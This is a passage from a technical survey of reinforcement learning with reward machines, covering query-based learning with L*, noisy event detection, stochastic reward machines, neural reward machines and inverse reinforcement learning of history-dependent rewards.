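The proofs also assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and can reset the environment at any time. Its labelling function must make no errors and report at most one event per step, whereas the reward machines in the earlier sections can react to combinations of events. The same sequence of events must always earn the same rewards.

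### Treasure-Map, Office-Bot and Cube

Rens and colleagues tested the method on three gridworlds. In each, the agent stays where it is on 5% of its actions. Treasure-Map is the treasure hunt from the first section, with extra actions for buying, selling and collecting. In Office-Bot, a robot asks the person in office A or B what they want, fetches mail or a doughnut, and delivers it. The robot earns 1 point for getting a request, 2 for picking up the item, 3 for delivering a doughnut and 4 for delivering mail. Cube is a 5 by 5 grid with two cells where the agent detects event $a$ and two where it detects event $b$.

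| | Treasure-Map | Office-Bot | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average reward per step | 9.884 | 0.383 | 0.1624 |
| Expert's value | 9 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Cost of a reset | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Membership queries | 835 | 6,060 | 850 |
| Counterexamples while exploiting a hypothesis | 509 | 152 | 248 |
| Trials | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The query and counterexample counts are averages over trials. Rens and colleagues report that the agent learned the correct machine in each domain. In Cube, the first hypothesis had a value below 0.15, so the agent explored at random, soon found a counterexample, and then learned the correct machine.

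The expert's values are between 78% and 92% of the optimum. Rens and colleagues could calculate the optimum from the true reward machine, so they knew that these values were achievable. A real expert would not have the machine and would have to estimate which values are achievable.

The counterexample counts appear to exceed the theoretical limit. L* should need no more counterexamples than the machine has states, and the smallest Office-Bot machine seems to have only about seven. The counts may include repeated encounters with the same error, but the paper does not explain the difference.

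In Office-Bot, the learned machine was smaller than the one Rens and colleagues had written, because L* merged two pairs of states. It probably merged them because L* can only learn distinctions recorded in the events, and the event for a delivery doesn't record which office received the item. Carrying mail for A and carrying mail for B then lead to the same later rewards.

### A baseline that forgets the order of events

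For comparison, Rens and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of a table. Its input was the agent's position, the current event and a count of how often each event had occurred since the last reset. The query-based agent collected much more reward than the deep Q-network in all three domains.

The counts discard the order of events, which these tasks depend on. An agent that has found the map, hired the guide and then collected the treasure should go to the jeweller. If it found the map, reached the treasure too early and then hired the guide, it should go back for the treasure. Once the agent has walked on from the last event, the network receives the same counts in both cases, so it can't learn to choose correctly in both, however long it trains.

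The query-based agent also knew from the start how its actions would move it, while the network had to learn this. Rens and colleagues say they aimed for a reasonable baseline rather than an excellent one. The results support the use of ordered memory, but they don't show whether L* would beat a network that can remember sequences.

### Queries that cannot occur

Boone and Rens found that this method fails in the Cookie domain. Their version has no hallway, and looking around and eating are separate actions. We again call their yellow and red rooms orange and green. The events are "button pressed", "cookie in green room", "cookie in blue room", "green room empty" and "blue room empty".

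L* begins by querying each event on its own, so one of its first queries is for the reward the agent receives if the first event of an episode is "cookie in blue room". But there is no cookie until the agent presses the button, so the agent can never produce this sequence. The original program does not detect that the sequence is impossible and searches forever.

Boone and Rens make two changes. First, a new function checks each query and inserts any missing events. For example, it changes "cookie in blue room" to "button pressed, cookie in blue room", which can occur. Second, the agent keeps making new plans until every event in the query has occurred. This is needed because even the corrected sequence occurs only if the cookie lands in the blue room, which happens half the time. If it lands in the other room, the original planner finds no way to complete the query but still outputs a policy,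 which the agent follows without success. Replanning can take a long time for long queries. If the agent must press the button three times and find the cookie in the blue room each time, only one attempt in eight succeeds.

Boone and Rens wrote the insertion function for the Cookie domain by hand, so they had to know which sequences are impossible, which events are missing and where to put them. This is a large part of what the agent was supposed to discover, namely that the button makes the cookie appear. They think a program could learn to make these corrections, but they did not try it.

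They report that the extended method learned the four-state machine in their experiments and that the original method could not. They don't report the number of trials, queries or steps, or any rewards, so we can't tell how reliable or efficient the extended method is.

The learned machine also contains transitions for impossible events, such as finding a cookie before pressing the button. These make the machine harder to read but are otherwise harmless, because the agent never uses them. For the same reason, *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* suggests a simpler remedy, answering impossible queries with an arbitrary reward. This avoids the hand-written function if the agent can recognise impossible queries, but the answers still affect the size of the machine. If every impossible sequence earns 0, for example, the learner may need extra states to track which sequences are possible.

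### Do the room and the machine state determine the next observation?

Boone and Rens also extend the theory by combining the environment with the reward machine. They argue that the pair of room and machine state determines the agent's next observation after each action. If so, nothing relevant is hidden, and the agent can plan in an ordinary MDP.

The claim fails just after the button press, and so does their definition of non-stationary labels. If the agent is in the blue room and the machine is in the state "cookie in either room", the agent is equally likely to see a cookie or an empty room when it looks around.

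The error carries over into their transition probabilities. They give the next pair $(s', u')$ the probability $T(s, a, s')$ whenever $u'$ is the machine state that follows from the observation. Looking around leaves the agent in the blue room with probability 1, but it can produce either of two observations, which lead to different machine states. Each resulting pair would get probability 1, so the probabilities would sum to 2.

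We can repair the definition by including the probability of each observation $z$:

$$p'\bigl((s',u') \mid (s,u),a\bigr) = \sum_{z:\ \delta_u(u,z) = u'} \Pr(s', z \mid s, u, a).$$

Now each outcome of the look has probability 1/2. If the machine is perfect, these probabilities define an ordinary MDP whose optimal policies are also optimal for the original problem. The main idea therefore still works, but the agent must know or estimate the observation probabilities, which the labelling function does not give.

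Rens and colleagues avoided this difficulty in Office-Bot, where the answer to the robot's question is also a coin toss. They made the toss move the robot to the front or the back of the office, and let its position determine the answer. This works because the robot can see where it is, whereas in the Cookie domain the result of the toss is hidden.

A second problem with the events is that, in Boone and Rens's version, eating always produces "room empty", whether or not there was a cookie. Suppose the agent presses the button, goes to the blue room and tries to eat without looking. The events are "button pressed, blue room empty" in either case, but the agent gets a reward of 1 if the cookie was there and 0 if it wasn't. No reward machine that reads only these events can output the right reward in both cases. This also violates L*'s assumption that every query has one correct answer.

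The four-state machine outputs a reward of 0 here, and its next state represents the cookie being in the other room. If the agent has just eaten the cookie, both the reward and the state are wrong, so the machine is not perfect for this version of the domain. The mistake also affects the best policy. An agent that looks before it eats needs 5.5 actions per cookie on average, counting the button press and all moves. An agent that eats without looking, and remembers whether it earned a reward, needs only 5. The machine can't support this faster policy because its input includes events but not rewards.

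A separate event for a successful meal would solve this problem, as the crumbs do in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*. Boone and Rens's guarantee for the expert's value relies on the earlier proof by Rens and colleagues, which assumes that events determine rewards. The guarantee would therefore need a better set of events and a new argument about random observations.

### Asking queries without a model

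Gaon and Brafman combine L* with reinforcement learning for an agent that does not know the transition probabilities. To answer a query, the agent tries to reproduce the query's sequence by performing its actions, but it cannot control how the environment responds. If the response differs from the one in the query, the agent continues the episode as ordinary exploration. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it records that the sequence earns no reward.

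They prove that the agent converges to an optimal policy if a finite automaton can recognise the rewarded histories, the underlying learning method converges, and every action always has some minimum probability of being chosen. But the proof assumes that the agent keeps trying to produce a sequence until it succeeds, so it doesn't cover sequences that can't occur, or the cut-off in their program, which can record a wrong answer for a sequence that is possible but rare.

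In their first experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between several options and earns a reward for a particular pattern, such as option 1 four times followed by option 3. The agent can produce any sequence of choices, and L* did much better than a method that builds an automaton from stored traces by merging states.

The second experiment used a 5 by 5 grid in which a robot cleaned stains and picked up fruit. Moves went in the intended direction only 60% of the time, and other actions failed 40% of the time. When the reward was for picking fruit after cleaning all the stains, the version with L* made little or no progress in 25 million steps, while one version with stored traces came close to the optimum after about 8 million. Gaon and Brafman explain that the agent could rarely produce the sequences in the queries, so L* slowly built a large automaton that fitted only that map. When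 the reward was for a shorter pattern, picking a fruit right after two moves to the right, L* reached the optimal policy and the method with stored traces did not.

*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu et al., 2020) addresses both weaknesses. Its agent keeps two sets of Q-values, one for earning rewards from the environment and one for answering queries. Each query asks whether a given sequence of events produces a given sequence of rewards. To learn how to make the events happen, the agent gives itself a reward of 1 each time it produces the next event in the query. If it has no answer after 500 episodes, it records "no" in the table but keeps the query on a list, and it corrects the table if the sequence turns up later.

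They tested the method on gridworld tasks in which the agent had to visit places or collect materials in a set order. On four of the five tasks, it learned an optimal policy and the three methods they compared it with did not. On the fifth, it needed about 4.0 million steps and the best alternative needed about 4.5 million. The paper describes this as "88.8% faster", but it is about 11% fewer steps.

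One of the losing methods was the search by Toro Icarte and colleagues from the previous section. Its failure is not very surprising, because it chooses a machine that predicts the next events, and in a fully observed grid, the order of earlier visits barely helps predict what the agent can encounter next. That order affects only the rewards, which the search ignores.

Xu and colleagues prove that their agent almost surely converges to an optimal policy if episodes last at least

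$$2^{|M|+1}(|A|+1) - 1$$

steps, where $|M|$ is the number of environment states and $|A|$ the number of machine states. For their office grid of 108 cells and a machine with four states, this is about $3 \times 10^{33}$ steps. Their episodes lasted between 200 and 800, so the good results don't depend on the theorem and the theorem doesn't explain them.

### Queries compared with recorded traces

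Queries are most useful when the agent can control what happens. Given correct answers, L* finds the smallest correct machine with a manageable number of questions. But Gaon and Brafman cite proofs that learning the exact automaton from arbitrary recorded examples is computationally hard, and that under standard cryptographic assumptions even finding a good approximation is computationally infeasible in general.

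| | Queries | Recorded traces |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent must be able to do | Restart the environment and produce chosen sequences | Obtain traces that are varied enough |
| What it must know | The events, and in Rens and colleagues' method also the transition probabilities | The events, and in Toro Icarte and colleagues' method also a maximum number of machine states |
| What theory promises | The smallest correct machine, if all answers are correct | A correct machine, if the traces contain enough evidence and the search finds the best fit |
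| Typical difficulty | Sequences that are rare or impossible | Sequences missing from the data |

Wu and colleagues argue that learning from recorded traces is often harder but has more practical value, because many applications allow little interaction. A hospital or a factory may have years of records but no safe way to restart the process and try an arbitrary sequence.

The two approaches also use different evidence. The queries in this section concern rewards, so they suit an agent that can see the state but doesn't know the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues' search uses the agent's next observations, so it suits an agent that must keep track of something hidden. In the Cookie domain, if the agent had an event for eating a cookie, a one-state machine would reproduce the rewards, so rewards alone would not lead to the four-state machine. Boone and Rens's method learns more states only because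 their events don't indicate whether the agent ate anything.

L* is also sensitive to mistakes in the answers to its queries. If the labelling function detects coffee where there was none, the agent may record the reward for the wrong sequence. L* then has to fit that entry like any other, and may add a state that the true reward machine doesn't have. Xu and colleagues' agent can change a "no" that it gave because it ran out of time, but their method still depends on correct labels, and they leave incorrect ones to future work.

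## What if events are detected unreliably or have not been named?

Most of the methods so far rely on a labelling function that never makes a mistake, but a real detector might mistake a cupboard in a camera image for a coffee machine. In some environments, nobody has decided which events matter.

### The effect of one false detection

Suppose the coffee robot has a detector for coffee machines that is correct 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is there. If the robot crosses 20 cells without coffee machines, the chance of at least one false detection is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. Over 100 cells it is 63%. One false detection moves the reward machine from $u_0$ (no coffee yet) to $u_1$ (carrying coffee), and no event leads back. The robot then walks to the office empty-handed, and the reward machine outputs a reward that the environment does not give. A missed detection does less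 harm, because the robot can return to the coffee machine and try again.

Parac and colleagues calculate how far the robot should trust such a detector. In their example, 2 of the 108 cells contain a coffee machine, so by Bayes' rule the probability that a detection is real is

$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65.$$

About a third of the detections are false because cells without coffee are so much more common.

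Instead of committing to $u_1$, the robot can keep a probability for each machine state. After one detection, it gives 0.35 to $u_0$ and 0.65 to $u_1$. In general, if $b_t(u)$ is the probability of machine state $u$ and $\Pr(\sigma)$ is the probability that the set of events $\sigma$ really occurred, the update is

$$b_{t+1}(u') = \sum_u b_t(u) \sum_{\sigma:\ \delta_u(u,\sigma) = u'} \Pr(\sigma).$$

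A policy that receives these probabilities can learn to be careful. For example, an unsure robot might pass the second coffee machine on its way to the office.

Li, Chen, Klassen and colleagues studied this problem in 2024 for agents that already have the correct reward machine. They treated it as a POMDP in which the true events, and therefore the machine state, are hidden. According to Parac and colleagues, Li's team compared the update above with three alternatives. One rounds each event's probability to yes or no. Another ignores the events and trains a recurrent neural network, which has its own memory. The third trains a recurrent network to estimate the machine state, but needs correct event labels during training.

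The update treats every detection as new evidence, a flaw that the third alternative addresses. If the robot stands still in the coffee cell and the detector keeps firing, the update raises the probability of $u_1$ from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. If a permanent fault in the detector caused the first error, further detections in that cell provide no new information, and the probability should stay at 0.65. If the errors are independent, two detections in the same cell should raise it to 0.995, and a detection followed by a non-detection should lower it to 0.02. The update leaves it at 0.65 in that last case because it can't move probability from $u_1$ back to $u_0$. Parac and colleagues acknowledge the problem of repeated detections but found it made little practical difference in their experiments.

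### Learning a machine from uncertain events

Prob-IRM, the method that Parac and colleagues propose, learns the reward machine as well as the policy. It works as follows:

1. The agent uses Bayes' rule to turn each detector's output into a probability that the event occurred. An episode becomes a noisy trace, which is a list of these probabilities.
2. The method draws ten ordinary traces from each noisy trace by deciding at random, with the given probabilities, whether each event occurred. It removes empty steps and repeats.
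3. Each distinct trace becomes an example of success, failure or an unfinished task. Its weight increases with the number of times it was drawn, and the method adjusts the weights so that common outcomes do not swamp rare ones.
4. ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, searches for the machine with the lowest total of rule length and weights of the examples it gets wrong.
5. The agent learns a policy from its observation of the environment and its probabilities for the machine states.
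6. At the end of each episode, the method compares these probabilities with the actual outcome. If they fit badly over many episodes, it learns a new machine and starts a new policy.

The weights let ILASP ignore examples that probably come from detector errors. Suppose the robot fetches coffee and delivers it, and its coffee detection has probability 0.8. About eight of the ten drawn traces then contain coffee followed by the office, and two contain only the office, as if coffee were unnecessary. But in other episodes the robot visits the office without coffee and does not finish the task, which gives the same short trace with a different outcome. No machine can fit both examples, which favors ignoring the one with the lower weight.

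Noise also affects the decision to relearn. With perfect detectors, a single contradictory trace proves the machine wrong. Prob-IRM instead measures the error as $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the machine assigned to the true outcome, and averages it over episodes. It relearns when this average exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical $p$ of about 0.55. The new machine replaces the old one only if it scores better on the examples.

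A trained policy produces a narrow range of traces, so Prob-IRM also generates examples from the current machine and gives them a quarter of the usual weight. This made learning much faster in a test with noisy detectors.

Reward shaping also gives the agent extra rewards for apparent progress. Each machine state gets a value $\Phi(u)$, the number of machine states minus the number of transitions still needed for success. For the coffee machine above, $\Phi$ is 2 in $u_0$, 3 in $u_1$ and 4 in $u_A$. When the robot's belief shifts from certainty in $u_0$ to probabilities of 0.35 for $u_0$ and 0.65 for $u_1$, the expected value of $\Phi$ rises from 2 to 2.65. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra reward is $0.99 \times 2.65 - 2 \approx 0.62$, compared with 0.97 for a certain detection.

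### How well Prob-IRM worked

Parac and colleagues tested the method on three OfficeWorld tasks and three tasks in WaterWorld, where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. For OfficeWorld they used five sets of ten random maps, and for WaterWorld five random starting arrangements. In the main tests, only the detector for the first required event was noisy, except that the coffee and mail detectors were both noisy when the agent could collect these in either order. A detection was real with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8.

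These noise levels are lower than they sound. If 2 of 108 cells contain coffee, a detector must be correct about 99.5% of the time for 80% of its detections to be real.

The comparison included an agent with a correct handwritten reward machine; ISA, a method that learns machines but ignores noise; and Recurrent PPO, a standard learning algorithm whose network has memory but no reward machine.

| Task | Prob-IRM | Recurrent PPO | ISA with noisy detectors |
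|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Solved at every noise level | Never reliable | Much worse than without noise |
| Coffee and mail, then office | Solved at every noise level | Failed | Much worse than without noise |
| Four places in order | Solved at 1 and 0.9, less reliable at 0.8 | Failed | Failed |
| Red, green and blue balls in order | Solved at every noise level | Much slower | Much worse than without noise |
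| Red before green, blue at any time | Solved at every noise level | Slower, but solved | Much worse than without noise |
| Four balls in order | Solved at every noise level | No progress | Failed, even without noise |

Prob-IRM's final performance was close to the handwritten machine's, except on the four-place task at the highest noise level, where one set of maps was particularly difficult. It usually took longer to reach that performance because it had to learn the machine first. ISA's failure on the last task without noise was probably due more to the experiment than to the method, since the researchers gave it many conflicting examples at once and it ran out of time.

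The agents with reward machines also received shaping rewards, so their advantage over Recurrent PPO may not come from the machine's memory alone. Shaping does not explain the gap on the coffee task, where Prob-IRM reached similar final performance without it, but the harder tasks were not tested without shaping.

When the detectors for coffee, decorations and the office were all noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the correct handwritten machine. False detections of coffee and the office gradually moved the handwritten machine's belief towards success, and the training episode stopped early. The machine Prob-IRM learned happened to build up this belief more slowly. So a correct description of the task is not always the best memory for an agent with unreliable detectors.

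The method performed worse on longer tasks. When 80% of detections were real, agents did well if they had to visit up to three places in order, worse with four, and much worse with five. If each required detection has an 80% chance of being kept in the random draw, only about a third of the drawn traces contain all five. Noise also increased the share of training time spent running ILASP. On the four-place task, this share averaged 0.2% without noise and 27% at the highest noise level, with a maximum of 75%.

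Prob-IRM still needs a list of events and the detectors' error rates. It also needs error-free signals of when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. Even then, it can learn a reward machine that is too simple. For example, if the task is to visit the coffee machine and then the office, but the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine, the learned reward machine requires only reaching the office. It works in that building but can reward the wrong behavior in one with another route.

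Relearning could also go on forever, even without noise. Suppose the agent has to visit either A or B, and the penalty for adding a second transition rule is larger than the penalty for leaving the examples for one of the two places unexplained. ILASP may then switch between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. Parac and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. In their example, each switch eventually needs more new traces than the last, and the thousandth switch would need about $10^{87}$.

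### When the rewards are noisy

Rewards can also vary by chance, even when the agent detects every event correctly. Suppose each coffee delivery gives a random reward between 0.9 and 1.1. The robot receives 0.97 after two empty steps between the coffee machine and the office, and 1.04 after three. A learner that must match every reward exactly has to add machine states to count the empty steps, and each new delivery can require more. If the same sequence of events later gives a different reward, no ordinary reward machine of any size fits the data.

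Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, replace each output number with a probability distribution. The machine still changes state in a fixed way when it reads events. To learn one, the agent needs an upper limit $\epsilon$ on the noise, such as the known tolerance of a measuring instrument. A machine fits the data if every recorded reward $r$ satisfies

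$$|r - \mu| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward that the machine predicts for that step.

When a reward breaks this rule, the learner first tries to adjust the machine's average rewards without changing its structure. If that fails, it searches for the smallest machine that fits all the recorded counterexamples, then uses the agent's experience to improve the averages. Only these averages have to be right, because two machines with the same average rewards have the same optimal policy.

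The method converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps exploring and the noise does not hide real differences. For example, the theorem excludes a case in which one delivery gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.2, another gives a reward between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon = 0.5$. The average rewards are 0.15 and 0.5, but a single output with an average of 0.5 would fit both.

Corazza and colleagues tested the method on a gridworld where the agent must find equipment, dig up gold or platinum and sell it at a market with varying prices. In ten runs, the method reached an optimal policy sooner than one that replayed each surprising sequence 20 times and averaged the rewards. An exact learner built ever larger machines until it ran out of time. In a farming task, the same sequence rarely occurred twice, so the averaging method got stuck trying to collect five samples of each. Without noise, all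 three methods did equally well.

A probabilistic reward machine makes the transitions random instead. *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (Corazza, Partovi Aria et al., 2024) gives the example of a coffee machine that makes bad coffee 10% of the time. When the agent collects a cup, the reward machine moves at random to "good coffee" or "bad coffee", and the delivery later earns 1 or 0.1 respectively. A stochastic reward machine could also represent the average reward of 0.91. The two models differ if the agent serves two offices from the same pot. A probabilistic machine can make both deliveries good or both bad, while a stochastic machine with a single "carrying coffee" state would draw each reward separately.

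Pressing the button in the Cookie domain could also be modeled as a random transition to "cookie in green room" or "cookie in blue room". But the agent cannot see which transition occurred, so it would need a belief over the machine states, which the four-state machine makes unnecessary.

### Finding events from rewards alone

If nobody has named the events, the agent can look for steps that seem to change later rewards. Hyde and Santos start from conflicts, in which the same state, action and next state earn different rewards. The coffee robot's last step into the office is an example.

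Their integer program assigns a machine state to the beginning and end of every recorded step. Whenever the same step starts in the same machine state, it must lead to the same next machine state and earn the same reward. The program first tries two machine states and adds more only if it has to. It then minimises the number of hidden triggers, which are the different steps that change the machine state. In the coffee task, the trigger would be the move into the coffee machine's cell.

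The agent learned to act optimally in four OfficeWorld tasks, with ten trials of each. The total solving time was about 0.1 seconds for delivering coffee, but 4,200 seconds for coffee and mail and 12,000 for visiting four rooms in order. On the coffee-and-mail task, some of the learned machines covered only one of the two orders in which the task can be done, which was enough to earn the reward but did not fully describe the task.

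Intermediate rewards made the search much faster. In a second gridworld, the agent cooks, eats and leaves, with small penalties for cooking and a larger reward for a well-cooked meal. The program needed 4.4 seconds when the agent received each reward as it was earned, and about 1,100 seconds when it received only the total at the end. In a harder version with washing up, the program needed 154 seconds and more than 100,000 seconds, respectively. Intermediate rewards partly substitute for named events because they indicate where the histories differ.

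Hyde and Santos's method needs no list of events and no detectors, but it needs discrete states and noise-free rewards. Each trigger is also a particular move on a particular map. The program does not learn that a cell contains coffee, so it would have to find a new trigger if somebody moved the coffee machine.

### Neural reward machines

Neural networks can learn detectors that work on images. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) assumes that the designer knows the reward machine but has no detector for its events. In one example, an agent sees pictures of a grid and must visit a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order. A network estimates the probability of each possible event from each picture. These estimates update the probabilities of the machine's states, which are used to predict the reward. Training adjusts the network until the predicted rewards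 match those the agent received, so nobody has to label the pictures.

The rewards may not be enough to identify the events. The three items are interchangeable in this task, so a network that swaps "pickaxe" and "door" still predicts every reward correctly. The swap would matter in a task that required the pickaxe first. Umili and colleagues call a wrong solution that fits the data a reasoning shortcut, and they provide an algorithm that finds the shortcuts no amount of data could remove.

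*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) drops the assumption that the machine is known. The agent learns the machine's transitions and rewards, represented as tables of probabilities, together with the detector. A temperature setting pushes these probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the learned machine behaves more like an ordinary reward machine.

Dewidar and Umili tested the model on gridworld tasks in which the agent had to visit several items, sometimes in order and sometimes while avoiding others. The agent received either its coordinates or a picture. Over five runs per task, agents using the model generally earned more reward during training than agents with recurrent networks, especially when there were items to avoid. They suggest that the immediate penalties for touching those items made learning easier.

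Rewards were the only feedback, but the researchers also gave the model the correct number of events, five. Models with 5 and 30 machine states earned about the same reward, so the rewards do not show whether the model found the true machine. The learned events also have no names, so anyone who wants to understand the machine has to work out what each one means.

### Events from language and images

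A task description in ordinary language names many of the events. In *RM-VLM*, a language model reads the description, lists the events and writes the reward machine. A model that can interpret images then judges whether each event holds in a picture. *RM-VLM* uses Gemma-4-31B for both steps. The image model labels a fixed set of recordings, and a smaller network learns from these labels to detect the events quickly.

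The system also has a better way of updating its belief, which uses the detectors' error rates and an estimate of which events are plausible in each machine state. In one example, the agent must reach a red object, and every object is either a circle or a triangle. The image model wrongly detects "red" but no shape. Since "red" without a shape is impossible, a false alarm is more likely, and the belief that the agent has not yet reached a red object stays at 0.94. A machine that took the label as correct would register success immediately. If the model had detected both "red" and "circle", the same calculation would give a belief of about 0.84 that the agent had succeeded.

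The researchers tested four ways of tracking the machine state in a simulated robot scene with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube. The table shows the average success rate over five runs. The second column gives results for treating every label as correct, the third for using a belief like Prob-IRM's, and the last for using correct labels.

| Task | Trust every label | Belief from labels only | Belief with plausible events | Correct labels |
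|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer and open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The simpler belief did no better than trusting every label. A probability distribution over machine states helps only if the update uses the evidence well, and here that required knowing which events can occur together or in sequence. The labels for "window open" were especially poor. The image model was right in 59% of frames, while a detector that always output "no" would have been right in 64%.

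In GeoGrid, an 8 by 8 gridworld with coloured shapes, the labels were over 99% accurate and all the tracking methods did well. *RM-VLM* succeeded in 95% to 100% of episodes on the four tasks. Agents that imitated the recordings, or that used the image model to judge the whole task, never exceeded 34%. Randomly flipping 2% of the labels reduced success on two of the tasks to 79% and 85% with the fuller belief, and to 55% and 70% without any belief.

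These results still depend on human supervision. Experts wrote the events, reward machines and plausibility estimates that the agents used to learn their policies, and the researchers used correctly labelled recordings to measure the detectors' error rates. They tested the language model's output separately. It produced a machine equivalent to the expert's in 114 of 120 attempts when it also had to name the events, and in all 120 when it received the expert's events. The experiments support each part of the system, but in none of them did an agent learn to act from a machine written by the language model.

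## Can a history-dependent reward be inferred from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning lets a learner that never sees a reward infer a history-dependent one by watching an expert, which may be a person or another program. But several reward machines usually explain the same behaviour.

Inferring the expert's reward is harder than copying the expert's actions, but it lets an agent plan a new route on a new map, where the copied actions may be useless. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces inverse reinforcement learning to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell, whose method chooses the reward under which the expert beats every other policy by the largest margin. This works badly with real demonstrations, which are noisy and sometimes poor. Later methods therefore treat the expert's actions as random choices that favour better outcomes. Most of them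 still assume the reward is Markovian.

### Why a memoryless method fails

In the coffee task, the expert visits cell (4,6) twice in every demonstration, moving left towards the coffee machine the first time and down towards the office the second. A memoryless method treats the expert as going left half the time and down half the time, so it searches for a reward that makes the two moves equally attractive.

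An agent that chooses between the two moves at random goes straight to the office without coffee in half of its episodes. An agent that always chooses the same move either never fetches the coffee or walks back and forth past the machine forever.

Memoryless methods are less likely to succeed as tasks get longer. In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated aircraft to visit several types of region in a set order. On new maps, a memoryless method completed three such tasks with probabilities of 0.002, 0.02 and 0.003.

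### Yes-or-no answers from a demonstrator

Memarian and colleagues use L*, the query algorithm described two sections ago, to supply the missing memory. The learner proposes a sequence of regions, and the demonstrator tries to carry it out. The environment indicates whether the sequence completed the task. If it did, the demonstrator demonstrates it several times. If the demonstrator cannot carry out the sequence, the answer counts as a "no".

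L* turns these answers into a finite automaton, and the learner applies inverse reinforcement learning to the product process. If the resulting policy fails too often, the learner searches for a counterexample and asks more questions.

In the hardest task, the aircraft had to visit regions of types 0, 1, 2, 3 and then 0 again, and any other order meant failure. With the learned automaton, it succeeded with probability 0.96. With a simpler memory, which had one bit for each type of region already visited, the probability was 0.93 on the easiest task but only 0.11 on this one. Memarian and colleagues attribute this to the repeated region. All four bits are already on before the last visit and stay on after it, so the memory doesn't record whether the aircraft has finished. This may not be the whole explanation, because the bits contain enough information to guide the aircraft along the route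 up to that point.

The yes-or-no answers are a kind of reward signal, so this method needs more than demonstrations.

### Comparing the expert with random behaviour

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) infer a history-dependent reward from demonstrations alone in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. They restrict the reward to 1 for episodes that satisfy some rule about the whole history and 0 for all others, and search a list of candidate rules for the one that best explains the expert's behavior.

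Two numbers determine a rule's score: the share $\bar\varphi$ of demonstrations that satisfy it, and the probability $\tilde\varphi$ that random actions would satisfy it. If all $N$ demonstrations satisfy the rule, its weight is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\tilde\varphi}\right)^{N}.$$

A rule gets more weight the less often random actions satisfy it, because an expert who keeps doing something unlikely is probably doing it on purpose. With five demonstrations, a rule that random actions satisfy half the time gets a weight of $2^5 = 32$, while a rule they satisfy only 1% of the time gets a weight of $100^5$, or ten billion.

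The example is a gridworld with recharging stations, lava, water and towels. The robot already knows that it should recharge and avoid lava. It has to learn that, after getting wet, it must dry off on a towel before it recharges. A person demonstrated this five times. The program searched 930 candidate rules in about 95 seconds and found exactly the right one.

This result depends largely on the short list of candidates. Among rules that fit all the demonstrations, the most restrictive one always scores highest. If the list had included "follow one of these five paths exactly", that rule would have scored at least as high. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later removed the need for a fixed list. The method alternates between guessing which histories count as successes and finding automata that fit the guesses, and it can identify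 a task from one or two demonstrations.

### Bayesian inference over reward machines

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer a full reward machine, whose rewards can take more than two values, again using only the expert's behaviour. The learner is given the environment's transition probabilities, the labelling function, the number of machine states and the possible reward values, and must infer the machine's transitions and the reward on each one.

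For each candidate machine $R$, the learner feeds the events from the demonstrations into $R$. This gives a machine state $u$ for every step, so the candidate and the environment form an ordinary product process with optimal Q-values $Q_R$. The method assumes that the expert chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s, u, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q_R(s,u,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q_R(s,u,a')}}.$$

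This is the model of imperfect choice from the first section, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. The experiments use $\alpha = 50$.

A single move can be strong evidence for the correct coffee machine over a rival that rewards any visit to the office. The expert is in (4,6) without coffee and moves left, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Under the correct machine, left has a Q-value of 0.729 and the other moves have 0.590 because each wastes two steps, so the expert goes left with a probability of more than 99%. Under the rival machine, down has a Q-value of 0.9 and left has only 0.729, so the probability of left is about 0.0002. This one move therefore multiplies the odds of the correct machine against its rival by about 5,000.

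The prior favours simple machines. Each transition has a 3/4 chance of giving no reward and a 3/5 chance of leaving the machine state unchanged. In a three-state machine, a transition has a 1/5 chance of leading to each of the other two states, so each transition that changes the state makes the machine a third as probable as it would be if that transition left the state unchanged.

There are too many machines to score them all, so the program uses simulated annealing, a random search that becomes more selective over time:

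1. It starts with a random machine and computes the optimal Q-values for the product process.
2. It changes several of the machine's transitions and rewards at random. Changing just one at a time left early versions of the search stuck.
3. If the new machine scores better, the program moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability that depends on how much worse the new machine is.
4. It gradually makes smaller changes and accepts fewer bad moves, and at the end it returns the best machine it has seen.

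The probability of moving from $R_1$ to $R_2$ is

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{P(D \mid R_2)}{P(D \mid R_1)}\right)^{1/T} \frac{P(R_2)}{P(R_1)}\right),$$

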